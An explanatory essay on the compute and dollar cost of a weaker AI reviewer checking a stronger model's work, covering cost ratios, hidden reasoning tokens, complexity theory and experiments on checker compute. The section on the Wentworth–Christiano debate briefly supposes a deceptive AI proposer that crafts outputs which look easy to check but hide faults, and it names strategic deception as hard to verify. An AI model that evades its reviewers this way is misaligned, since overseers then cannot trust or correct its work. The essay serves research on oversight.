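# When a Weaker AI Reviewer Spends More on Checking Than a Stronger AI Spent on Producing

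## The cost of producing an answer and the cost of checking it

AI review is the use of one AI system to decide whether to accept another system's work. Software teams have adopted it because coding agents write changes faster than people can read them, and many plans for supervising very capable AI systems also depend on it. The proposer produces the work, and the reviewer, usually a weaker model that costs less to run, accepts or rejects it. For some kinds of work and some reviewers, checking an answer takes no less effort than finding one, so a modest reviewer may not keep up with a strong proposer, as people tend to assume it can.

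An issue in Django, a Python framework for building websites, asked whether the database filter `isnull` should reject any value other than true or false. A coding agent wrote a patch (a proposed change to the program) with a guard that refuses any value not in the pair (True, False). The patch edits the right code and includes its own test, but Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so the guard lets 1 through and the patch fails the official test, which the reviewer never sees. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), who describe the case in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave patches to six reviewers from older or smaller model tiers than GPT-5.4, the main agent they audited. When the smallest reviewer, with 8 billion parameters, saw only the changed lines, it accepted all nine patches in one test set that left out required behaviour. To reject the Django patch for the right reason, a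 reviewer has to do work the proposer skipped, either by thinking of the integer 1 or by running a test that happens to try it.

A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If it may also answer "uncertain", as Guo and colleagues' reviewers may, it can lower both rates by deciding fewer cases, so any report of these rates must also give the share of cases it decided.

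The share of accepted work that is wrong depends on both of the reviewer's error rates and on how much of the work it receives is wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found that 16.7% of Django patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, failed a stronger set. At that rate, 167 of 1,000 such patches are wrong. A reviewer with a false acceptance rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 10% would accept about 84 of the wrong patches and 750 of the correct ones. About one in ten accepted patches would still be wrong, and the reviewer would have rejected 83 correct ones.

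### Why checking looks cheap

People usually assume that checking an answer takes less work than producing it, and there are good examples of this. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid only means reading its rows, columns and boxes. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second. The AI researcher Jason Wei named the pattern in an essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and the P versus NP problem in computer science concerns a formal version of it. Programmers also see the pattern when they use chatbots. In *Generate but verify* (2025), Bob Carpenter describes having a model write plotting code whose exact commands he can never remember, though he can verify the result.

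Wei does not claim that the asymmetry holds everywhere. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but testing it takes years. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests, but that preparation counts toward the total effort of checking.

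In programming, *LLM verification* (2025) classifies checking whether code passes a specific test as taking little work, and checking whether it fulfils its specification as taking a lot. In the Django case, the agent supplied a specific test, but the reviewer had to determine whether the patch met the issue's requirements.

These examples mostly compare two jobs done by equally able workers. A weaker reviewer costs less per unit of checking but may need many more units to reach the same verdict, so whether the trade is a good one depends on how much each unit saves and how many extra units are needed.

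### The cost ratio

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about four characters in English. Running a trained model takes roughly 2 × N × T arithmetic operations, called its inference compute, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. The formula includes a 2 because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) counts only the active parameters.

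Suppose the proposer has 100 billion active parameters and uses 10,000 tokens, which takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A reviewer with 10 billion active parameters that uses 20,000 tokens performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, a fifth as many, despite using twice as many tokens.

The general formula needs three quantities:

- the token ratio λ, the tokens used in one check divided by the tokens used to produce the output;
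- the per-token discount d, how many times cheaper a reviewer token is than a proposer token;
- the repeats k, the number of separate checks of the same output.

If the proposer used T tokens at a cost of c each, production cost Tc. One check uses λT tokens at c/d each, and k checks cost kλTc/d. Dividing by Tc gives the cost ratio, the cost of checking one output to a stated error rate over the cost of producing it:

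**R = kλ/d**

Checking costs more than producing when kλ exceeds d. With d = 10, a single check that uses twice the proposer's tokens (k = 1, λ = 2) gives R = 0.2. With the same cheap model, four checks that each use eight times the proposer's tokens (k = 4, λ = 8) give R = 3.2.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, define λ in the same way but use one model to produce and check solutions, so d is 1. They compared two ways of picking an answer to competition mathematics problems: a majority vote over many solutions, and a model that checks each solution up to 32 times. When they counted only the compute used to produce solutions, checking matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions. But each check could run to twice the length of a solution, which makes R = 64 for a solution with 32 checks. When they included the compute used for checks, checking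 needed eight times as much compute as voting to do equally well.

Outsiders know little about how companies build the models they sell by the token, so prices have to stand in for compute. Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens and Claude Haiku 4.5 at $5, so the discount d was exactly 10. The newer Fable 5.2 costs $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement, which lowers d to 8 if Haiku's price has not changed. OpenAI charges $40 for its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra, $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol and, according to its price list, $0.50 for the much smaller GPT-6 Luna.

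| Proposer and reviewer | d | R, one check at λ = 2 | R, four checks at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Fable 5.2, Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Fable 5.1, Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Luna | 80 | 0.025 | 0.4 |

The last row looks cheap only because the table holds k and λ fixed. A reviewer at an eightieth of the price may need longer checks and more of them, or it may never be good enough. Guo and colleagues found that parameter count did not consistently predict review quality across their six reviewers, so we can't tell from a model's size how much checking it would need.

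### What to count

The proposer's side of the ratio should include everything spent to produce the output the reviewer receives. If the proposer wrote five drafts and submitted one, all five count. Hidden reasoning counts too, so the length of an answer is a poor guide to how much was spent producing it. Most strong models now generate reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI hides these tokens but bills them as output, and says a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Anthropic shows at most a summary of the reasoning and charges the same whether or not it shows one.

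The visible length of an answer understates the tokens used to produce it, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every answer token in four older OpenAI models, including o1 and o3. The ratio was much lower in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), where a model assessing 22 human rights cases averaged 1,700 to 3,500 hidden tokens, depending on the prompt, and 1,000 to 1,300 visible ones.

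Leaving out the hidden tokens can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the proposer spends 25,000 hidden tokens and then writes a 1,000-token answer, and a reviewer with d = 10 spends 13,000 tokens on one check. Counting only the visible answer gives λ = 13 and R = 1.3, which wrongly suggests that checking costs more than producing. The proposer actually used 26,000 tokens, so λ is 0.5 and R is 0.05. With only 2,500 hidden tokens, the true R would be about 0.37, and counting only the visible answer would still overstate it by a factor of 3.5.

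Leaving out hidden reasoning also understates the cost of the reviewer, whose visible output may be a single word. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) asked models for a one-character label, and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated 126 hidden tokens to produce it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, marks some of its cost figures as lower bounds because they assume 80 output tokens per check and leave out the reasoning that the provider also bills.

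Reviewers read far more than they write, because they take in the task, the output, the files around it and the result of every tool call. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens drive the cost of coding agents, and a reviewer that explores a code base is one. For the models in the table, both companies charge a fifth as much for input as for output, so each input token should count as a fifth of an output token when measuring cost in dollars. A check that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 2,000 uses 52,000 tokens in total but costs as much as 12,000 output tokens. The proposer's tokens need the same conversion before anyone calculates λ.

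Repeated checks cost even less when they share the same input. With Haiku 4.5, rereading stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price, so four checks of one long file cost less than four times as much as one check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calculates cost this way, counting the prompt once and adding up the output of 16 separate judgments.

The 2 × N × T rule underestimates the computation needed for long inputs, which matters to anyone who runs models on their own hardware. It leaves out attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones and grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many output tokens per second a large share of the world's newest chips could generate with one open model. The estimate fell 40-fold, from 20 billion to 500 million, when the input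 per request grew 16-fold, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

Tool fees are the same for a small model as for a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search costs as much as 2,000 output tokens from Haiku 4.5, or 20,000 from GPT-6 Luna. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had an AI agent fact-check articles written by other models. An article by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 cents to write and an estimated 17.89 cents to check. Searches accounted for 11.5 of those cents, so R would have been above 8 even if the reviewer's tokens had been free. The benchmark priced a search at 2.5 cents, but at 1 cent the searches alone would still have cost more than three times as much as the article. When there are fees, R is kλ/d plus the fees divided by the cost of production.

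Running code also costs money. The 270 reviews by Claude Haiku 5.5 that Shen and colleagues analysed cost $1.23 in model charges, under half a cent each, excluding the cloud machines on which the reviewer ran its tests. Five minutes in the smallest container that OpenAI rents out costs about three quarters of a cent, so for a cheap reviewer the machine can cost more than the model.

Failed runs also count toward the cost. OpenAI warns that a response that hits its token limit while reasoning still costs money, even if it produces no visible answer. Retrying adds to that cost. Costs also vary by chance. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two runs of the same prompt differed 30-fold in tokens, though its own reruns varied by a factor of only 1.34. A usable R is therefore the total cost of checking many outputs divided by the total cost of producing them.

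### The error rate behind a cost ratio

A reviewer that approves every answer without reading it has a cost ratio, R, of zero, a false rejection rate of zero, and a false acceptance rate of 100%. A reviewer can reach any R by giving up enough accuracy, so R is meaningful only when reported with both error rates.

Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 Django patches, 55 of them wrong, at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Haiku, the smallest, accepted 78% of the wrong patches at low effort and 51% at high effort. Its reviews cost about twice as much at high effort as at medium. The cost of a Haiku review in the formula therefore depends on the error rate.

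When the requirement is strict, there may be no reviewer that meets it, and so no cost to compare. The best of the nine combinations of model and effort, the larger Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches. A team that could tolerate 50% could have compared the prices of several reviewers, but no single review at any of these settings would have met a 10% limit. A low price per token does not show whether repeated reviews would meet it.

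The error rate also depends on what counts as wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failed test may check something the issue didn't require. Without those patches, the experiment no longer establishes that high effort lowers false acceptance for any of the three models. Anyone deciding how extensive a review should be therefore has to define a correct output before measuring the resources needed to recognise one.

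## Which outputs can be checked cheaply in principle

Some definitions of a correct output take far more work to apply than others, even when everyone agrees on them. Suppose a university must fit 60 exams into 10 time slots so that no student has two at once. A proposer may search for a long time before it finds a timetable that works, but a reviewer can check it by looking through each student's exams for two in the same slot. If the proposer reports that no such timetable exists, the reviewer has no timetable to check and may have to repeat the whole search.

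### Problems with a quick check built in

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, sorts yes/no questions by how fast the work grows as the question gets longer. The class P contains every question that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. A question belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is extra material supplied with the answer that lets an algorithm check it in polynomial time. "Can these exams fit into 10 slots?" is in NP because a working timetable serves as the certificate.

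Every question in P is also in NP, since a reviewer that can answer the question quickly needs no certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions outside P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check and slow to find, but nobody has proved this. The definition of NP guarantees a quick check of a "yes" answer that comes with a certificate, but not of a "no" answer or of answers to questions outside NP. For example, nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would prove, for every impossible timetable, that it is impossible. A reviewer can check more answers by questioning a proposer, as in interactive proofs, or by hearing two proposers argue, as in debate, but a reviewer working alone has to do the search itself.

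Checking an answer to a problem in NP can still be slow. A check whose steps grow as the tenth power of the input's length counts as polynomial, but doubling the length multiplies the work by 1,024. The classes also describe the hardest questions of each length, while many real timetabling problems are easy to solve. Knowing that a problem is in NP therefore isn't enough to determine λ, the ratio of checking tokens to producing tokens.

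### Programs that halt

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people who have thought a lot about P and NP carry over the intuition that checking is easier than producing to problems where it has no basis. He writes that the intuition holds among problems that are easy to check, which is a much less impressive claim than the general one. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. A reviewer can run a program and wait, but if it is still running after a year, the reviewer still doesn't know whether it will ever halt.

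Some programs are easy to check despite Turing's proof. One commenter noted that a program with no loops and no calls to itself always halts, and a reviewer can see that quickly. Other programs are nearly impossible to check. For example, a short program could work through every possible proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic and stop if it finds a contradiction. To show that it never stops, a reviewer would have to prove the axioms consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency.

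The example works because the proposer can pick a program it understands, while the reviewer has to check whatever program it receives. Another commenter found the same pattern in factoring, the standard example of an easy check. A proposer can quickly multiply two 1,000-digit primes, then give the reviewer only the product and claim that it has exactly two prime factors. The reviewer knows of no practical way to confirm this without factoring the number. If the proposer also provides the primes, the check becomes trivial.

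For a yes/no question, checking never has to take more work than answering from scratch because, as a third commenter pointed out, a reviewer can ignore the proposer's evidence and answer the question itself. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, people tend to picture all checking this way, as retracing the steps that led to the answer. When checking does work this way and the reviewer is as capable as the proposer, the ratio R of checking effort to producing effort stays at about 1 or below, unless the proposer guessed.

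This limit is less useful for a weak reviewer, which may need many more tokens than the proposer to answer the question, or may be unable to answer it at all. The limit also doesn't apply when a request has many correct answers. For example, a reviewer checking whether a program halts could write its own program that halts, but that wouldn't show whether the first one does.

### Sending hard cases back

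Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, replied to Wentworth in the comments that the reviewer can refuse an output that is too hard to check. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and an exact meaning of "tall", but the reviewer can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a reviewer that wanted a halting program and got a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for a different one.

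This answers the halting example, because someone who just needs any program that halts can require one without loops and lose nothing. Another commenter observed that websites do something similar. Most don't let users post raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. Instead, they accept simpler formatting codes, which are much easier to check.

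Refusing every output that isn't in an easily checked form also excludes some good ones. A user of such a website can't post an interactive chart, even a harmless one. A program without loops can't work through a list of unknown length, so banning loops rules out most useful software. An engineering design that is better than its rivals for reasons the reviewer can't follow would also be refused. Whoever runs the review then has to choose between accepting a worse design, doing a check that takes more work, and trusting the proposer.

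Requiring outputs in a checkable form also increases the number of attempts. If only one output in five arrives in a form the reviewer can check, the proposer has to produce five, on average, for each one that gets a full check. All five count as production, so R falls while total spending rises. Giving the proposer a list of accepted forms in advance can avoid much of this waste.

Wentworth objected that a proposer trying to deceive the reviewer will look for an output that seems easy to check but isn't, rather than a borderline case, and the reviewer won't know to send it back. Christiano expected that somebody could point out the trick, and the reviewer would then no longer think the case was obvious. He had looked at some entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks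 fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice the tricks that defeat this method, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

Christiano replied that we should look at cases where the truth comes out anyway. For example, someone who claims that a piece of software is vulnerable can demonstrate it by breaking in. That is a fair test, but the contest entries don't settle the matter, because humans wrote them and Christiano was giving his impression of a few.

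### Finding one fault and showing that there are none

A single counterexample is enough to prove an output wrong, as the integer 1 was in the Django case. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that if a language model points out a possible bug, he can judge whether it is real much more easily than he could have found it. Christiano likewise says that a correct claim of a security problem is easy to verify.

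A reviewer has to cover every case to show that an output has no faults. One commenter asked Christiano what use it was for an AI to point out one problem after another, when people want to know that the code does exactly what they intended. Another mentioned checking that a plan contains no hidden message. Even if there is no message, being able to read the whole plan doesn't make it easy to show that.

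The difference is easy to miss because people use the same words for both kinds of checking. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei says that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but people can quickly check that it works. They can quickly check that photos load, but they can't quickly check that no stranger can ever read a private message.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a proposer uses 10,000 tokens to write new rules for a welfare benefit, and the new rules must never pay anyone less than the old ones. The payment depends on 20 yes/no facts about the claimant, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations. The reviewer uses 50 tokens to work out the old and new payments for one combination, and each of its tokens costs a tenth as much as one of the proposer's (d = 10).

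| The reviewer's job | Combinations tried | Tokens | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a failure that someone has pointed out | 1 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Find a failure when 1% of combinations fail | about 100 | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| Show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% fail | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 |
| Find a failure when only one combination fails | about 524,000 | 26 million | 262 |
| Show that no combination fails | 1,048,576 | 52 million | 524 |

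The 0.3% comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If n randomly chosen cases all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all cases fail. After 1,000 passes, about 3,100 combinations could still be wrong. That might be acceptable if each wrong combination described only a handful of claimants, but not if one described every widowed pensioner, or if someone who stood to gain from a fault could choose which case to submit.

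A reviewer can often avoid trying every combination. If the old and new payments are both sums of four amounts, each depending on its own five facts, then 4 × 32 = 128 calculations are enough and R drops to 0.064. A reviewer that can run code could even test all million combinations with very little compute. With 60 facts, the proposer might need only three times as many tokens to write the longer rules, but there would be more than 10¹⁸ combinations, and a machine testing a billion per second would need over 36 years to check them all.

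Much of the argument between Wentworth and Christiano is about which of these jobs the reviewer has to do. Wentworth said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He argued that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either. He agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but thought delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud. In the benefit example, a reviewer could meet a standard like Christiano's at an R of 0.5 or less, while a standard like Wentworth's could require an R of 524.

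### Properties nobody has specified

A script can test the benefit rules only because somebody wrote down exactly what the rules must do. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth considers things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a carpet and a refrigerator. He expects that researching any one of them in depth would usually reveal defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know what to look for when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no incentive to do better. In the comments he adds the example of a desk and screen that hold his neck at an awkward angle. He notices the problem only when his neck hurts, and then has to work out the cause.

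Wentworth contrasts this with the view, which he ascribes to Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy, so people can delegate almost anything, including making AI systems safe. He gives that view almost no chance of being right. Christiano may not hold it, though. Mark Xu, who had worked with Christiano, called the description inaccurate and said that Christiano considers it hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the claim is only that checking is easier than producing. By that standard, a refrigerator with hidden defects is a counterexample only if building a better one would take less effort than noticing the defects.

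Shah is right about what the comparison requires. As another commenter put it, people can tell that a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one, so R is tiny for that property. But a buyer who checks only the properties that come to mind doesn't know how often the product fails on the others, and the false acceptance rate for those could be anything. When Xu accused Wentworth of suggesting that most important properties are hard to check, Wentworth defended only the narrower claim that a single property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't check it. One of his candidates for such a property is whether an AI system is strategically deceiving people.

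The household goods are weak evidence even for the narrower claim, because Wentworth reports only what he expects to find. He admits that testing this expectation would take detailed research into many products.

Wentworth's other examples are more useful for working out what extra checking could achieve. In one, he wants to know which refrigerator is best for him by his own long-term values, but he can't write down a test for that. Even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. Another commenter pointed out that this has little to do with NP. Some well-defined problems would take an enormous amount of computing to solve, but nobody can describe a computation that would choose the refrigerator. More checking wouldn't help until Wentworth had a better idea of what he wanted.

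Some outputs have a clear standard but are hard to check because information is missing. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If it fails, the worker who made one backup connector can't tell whether that part was to blame. Finding out would mean isolating the failed parts, which would be a large and expensive project in itself. He makes a similar point about a medical paper on inflammation after skull surgery. A reviewer can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to show that the result is true. Rereading it 50 times wouldn't help, though repeating the experiment might settle the question.

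Sometimes a customer could write the standard down, but only with a lot of work. Wentworth says that formally specifying what a contractor's code should do takes at least as much work as writing the code. If the customer needs that specification only for the review, the work of writing it counts toward R.

### Judging a new kind of output

Four questions give a rough idea of what a check will cost before anyone pays for one.

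1. **Can someone say in advance what would make the output wrong?** If not, no amount of review will produce a meaningful error rate, and the money is better spent on deciding what the output is for.
2. **Can the reviewer get the information that would settle the matter?** *LLM verification* lists medical papers among the things that are costly to verify. If the answer depends on a new trial, the trial is part of the cost of checking.
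3. **Is one example enough, or does the reviewer have to cover every case?** If it has to cover every case, multiply the number of cases by the cost of each, then look for a way to split them into independent groups. A random sample is much cheaper, provided that a few failures are tolerable and nobody can seek them out.
4. **Can the reviewer send back what it can't check?** If so, estimate how many outputs it will send back, and how much worse the checkable ones are than the best available.

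The exam timetable with no clashes does well on all four. The claim that the exams can't fit into nine slots does poorly on the third, because the reviewer has to rule out every possible arrangement. A timetable that is "fair to students" fails the first until the university defines "fair", for example as nobody sitting more than two exams in a day. After that, checking for fairness takes a reviewer about as little work as checking for clashes.

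## How many tokens a check takes in experiments

The token ratio λ has to be measured for each kind of work. Most of the measurements come from researchers who were studying a slightly different question. They wanted to know whether more attempts or more checking would give better answers with a fixed amount of compute for each mathematics problem. To compare the two fairly, they had to count both toward the same total, so their results also show how much compute checking takes relative to producing.

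### Checking compared with voting

The simplest way to use extra attempts is majority voting, in which a model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer is selected. Correct attempts agree, while mistakes often lead to different wrong answers. Voting needs no reviewer, but it works only when answers are short enough to compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter.

Singhi and colleagues compared voting with a reviewer that reads a problem and one solution, works through the steps in writing, and ends with a yes or no on whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is the solution's score. The reviewer checks every solution several times, and the one with the highest average score wins, so a correct solution can win even if it appears only once.

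They calculated the cost of both methods with one formula:

**C = S(1 + λV)**

Here S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks of each one (the same quantity as k), and C is the total compute, with one solution counting as 1. Voting involves no checks, so C equals S. The same model produced and checked the solutions, so λV equals R.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. A copy of the model trained for checking then reviewed the solutions. Singhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check, so they set λ at 2. Checking needed 8 times as much compute as voting to match voting's best result, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. The formula can produce multiples this large. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, which take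 128 units of compute, while 256 solutions with 32 checks each take 256 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 16,640 units.

They repeated the comparison with other models and with two harder tests, AIME (an advanced high-school competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model (both roles) | Test | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed for the gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
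| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to check | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | not reported | 256× | 2.5% |

The multiple needed to match voting runs from 4 to 64, so the figure of eight can't be assumed to hold for other tasks. The AIME 2024 result shows that checking helps most on problems where the majority of attempts are wrong. The most common answer is then often wrong too, but a reviewer can still pick out a rare correct one.

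The researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter reviewer on example checks. GPT-4o wrote these with access to the correct solution, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. The trained reviewer needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only written instructions, even though its checks could be twice as long. Longer checks can therefore use less compute in total if the reviewer has to repeat them far less often.

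The λ of 2 is a ratio of length limits, not of measured lengths. Singhi and colleagues chose it because GPT-4o's example checks tended to be longer than the solutions. If the trained reviewer usually stopped well short of its limit and the solutions didn't, checking took fewer tokens relative to the solutions than they calculated.

They also worked out how to divide a growing budget by finding, for each budget, the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution that gave the highest success rate, then fitting a curve to each. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the best split has 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks on each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for the Qwen model, and 0.69 and 0.43 for the larger Llama, so solutions grew faster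 than checks in all three cases. Checks per solution still grew, so the best R rises with the budget. With the exponent of 0.39, it rises sixfold when the budget rises a hundredfold.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tried these exponents as a fixed rule on other tasks, counting each check the same as one solution. The rule did fairly well at its intended purpose, deciding how often to consult AI judges. It came within 0.05 percentage points of the best possible plan on 500 MATH problems and within 1.2 points on GPQA, while checking everything nine times fell short by 1.7 and 3.8 points. In another experiment on MATH, the rule lost 12 points because it always chose the strongest proposer, and small budgets didn't cover even one attempt by that model. Iyengar acknowledges that Singhi and colleagues never meant their rule to choose between proposers.

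### Checks that are shorter than solutions

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, report a much lower λ in an appendix. They took 181 mathematics problems that models solve 70% to 80% of the time on average. When GPT-4o solved the problems itself, it used 483 tokens per problem and was right 95.2% of the time. They then had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solve the problems and GPT-4o only check the solutions. Qwen3-4B used 551 tokens per problem and GPT-4o used 193, so λ was about 0.35 (193/551). The solutions GPT-4o accepted were right 95.4% of the time.

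The saving for GPT-4o is smaller than the 193-token figure suggests, because that figure can't include reading the solutions, which averaged 551 tokens. At a fifth of the output price, reading a solution adds the equivalent of 110 output tokens, so checking is 1.6 times cheaper than solving, not 2.5 times. There were also few errors to catch, because Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time without the check.

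R can be high even though λ is low. For other comparisons in the paper, Zhou and colleagues assume that GPT-4o uses 100 billion parameters per token, 25 times as many as Qwen3-4B. On that assumption d is 0.04, and a check that uses a third of the proposer's tokens takes almost nine times the proposer's compute. The arrangement still saves compute, since having GPT-4o solve everything would take more than twice as much as using the two models together. But it does so because the proposer uses little compute, and a weak model reviewing a strong one would reverse those roles.

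When Singhi and colleagues had GPT-4o check small models' solutions to mathematics problems, its checks tended to be longer than the solutions. When Zhou and colleagues did the same, the checks tended to be about a third as long as the solutions. The problems and the small models differed, but the instructions probably explain much of the gap. Singhi and colleagues told GPT-4o to grade the solution step by step and gave it the correct solution to compare, while Zhou and colleagues asked for an explanation and a verdict. Whoever writes the reviewer's instructions therefore partly decides λ, and can lower it by asking for less scrutiny.

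### Reviewers that output only a score

A reviewer can score a solution without writing out any reasoning. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to read a solution and output a single number. They compared the compute it used for 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem with the compute used by Heimdall, a reviewer that reasons in text and was built from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the proposer.

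| Step | Operations | R |
|---|---|---|
| Producing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Scoring each one | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
| One written check of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.55 |

The scorer uses little compute because it is small, writes no reasoning, and reads only the proposer's final write-up, not the hidden reasoning behind it. The R of 1.55 for a written check is not far from the λ of 2 that Singhi and colleagues assumed.

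The scorer was also less accurate than voting. With 32 solutions to choose from, picking the highest-scoring one gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote and 51.9% for a single attempt. Combining the scores with the vote did best, at 69.1%, a gain of 2.5 points over voting for 2% more compute. Two written checks per solution were better only when the compute available for a problem exceeded 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than it takes to produce 32 solutions.

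These results are less encouraging for someone reviewing a single patch or plan, who has no vote to combine with the score. Montgomery and colleagues measured how often the selected answer was right, not how many wrong solutions would pass if the scorer had to accept or reject each one.

A scorer can also take a lot of compute if it is larger than the proposer. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used a scorer with 7 billion parameters to guide a proposer with 1.5 billion. Reading a token with that scorer takes 4.7 times as much compute as producing it with the proposer. Their main results measure compute in generated tokens, so a scorer that generates none appears to use none. They also tested a scorer with only about 20 million parameters, which reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. This one needs very little compute, but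 companies that sell models by the token don't normally give customers access to the activations.

### Weaker reviewers with a varying budget

None of the token counts so far come from a weaker model writing out checks of a stronger model's work. The reviewers that reasoned in text were copies of the proposer, models built from it, or, in GPT-4o's case, a far larger model. Montgomery and colleagues' scorer was weaker than its proposer, but it made only one pass over each solution and couldn't use more computation on a hard one. Zhou and colleagues had weak models check strong models' solutions and found that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, but each reviewer checked a solution only once.

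The proposers were also small by today's standards, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the answers were short. A reviewer can check a number by solving the problem itself and comparing results, as Zhou and colleagues saw their reviewers do. This method fails for a 2,000-line program, because two correct programs may share almost no lines.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* comes closest to a direct test. The researchers deliberately used modest reviewers, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to check mathematical proofs, many of them by stronger models. They capped the false rejection rate at 5% and varied the number of tokens spent on each proof. On problems from the Putnam, a university competition, they gave gpt-oss-120b about 128,000 tokens per proof, counting both reading and writing. It accepted 59% of the wrong proofs when it gave repeated verdicts on the whole proof.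 It accepted 14% when some calls suggested possible errors in each part of the proof and others judged whether each one was real and serious. Training the model for the judging step lowered the share of wrong proofs it accepted to 5%.

How the reviewer used its tokens mattered more than how many it had. Increasing the number of whole-proof verdicts from 16 to 64 took about four times as many tokens but left the false acceptance rate at about 60%.

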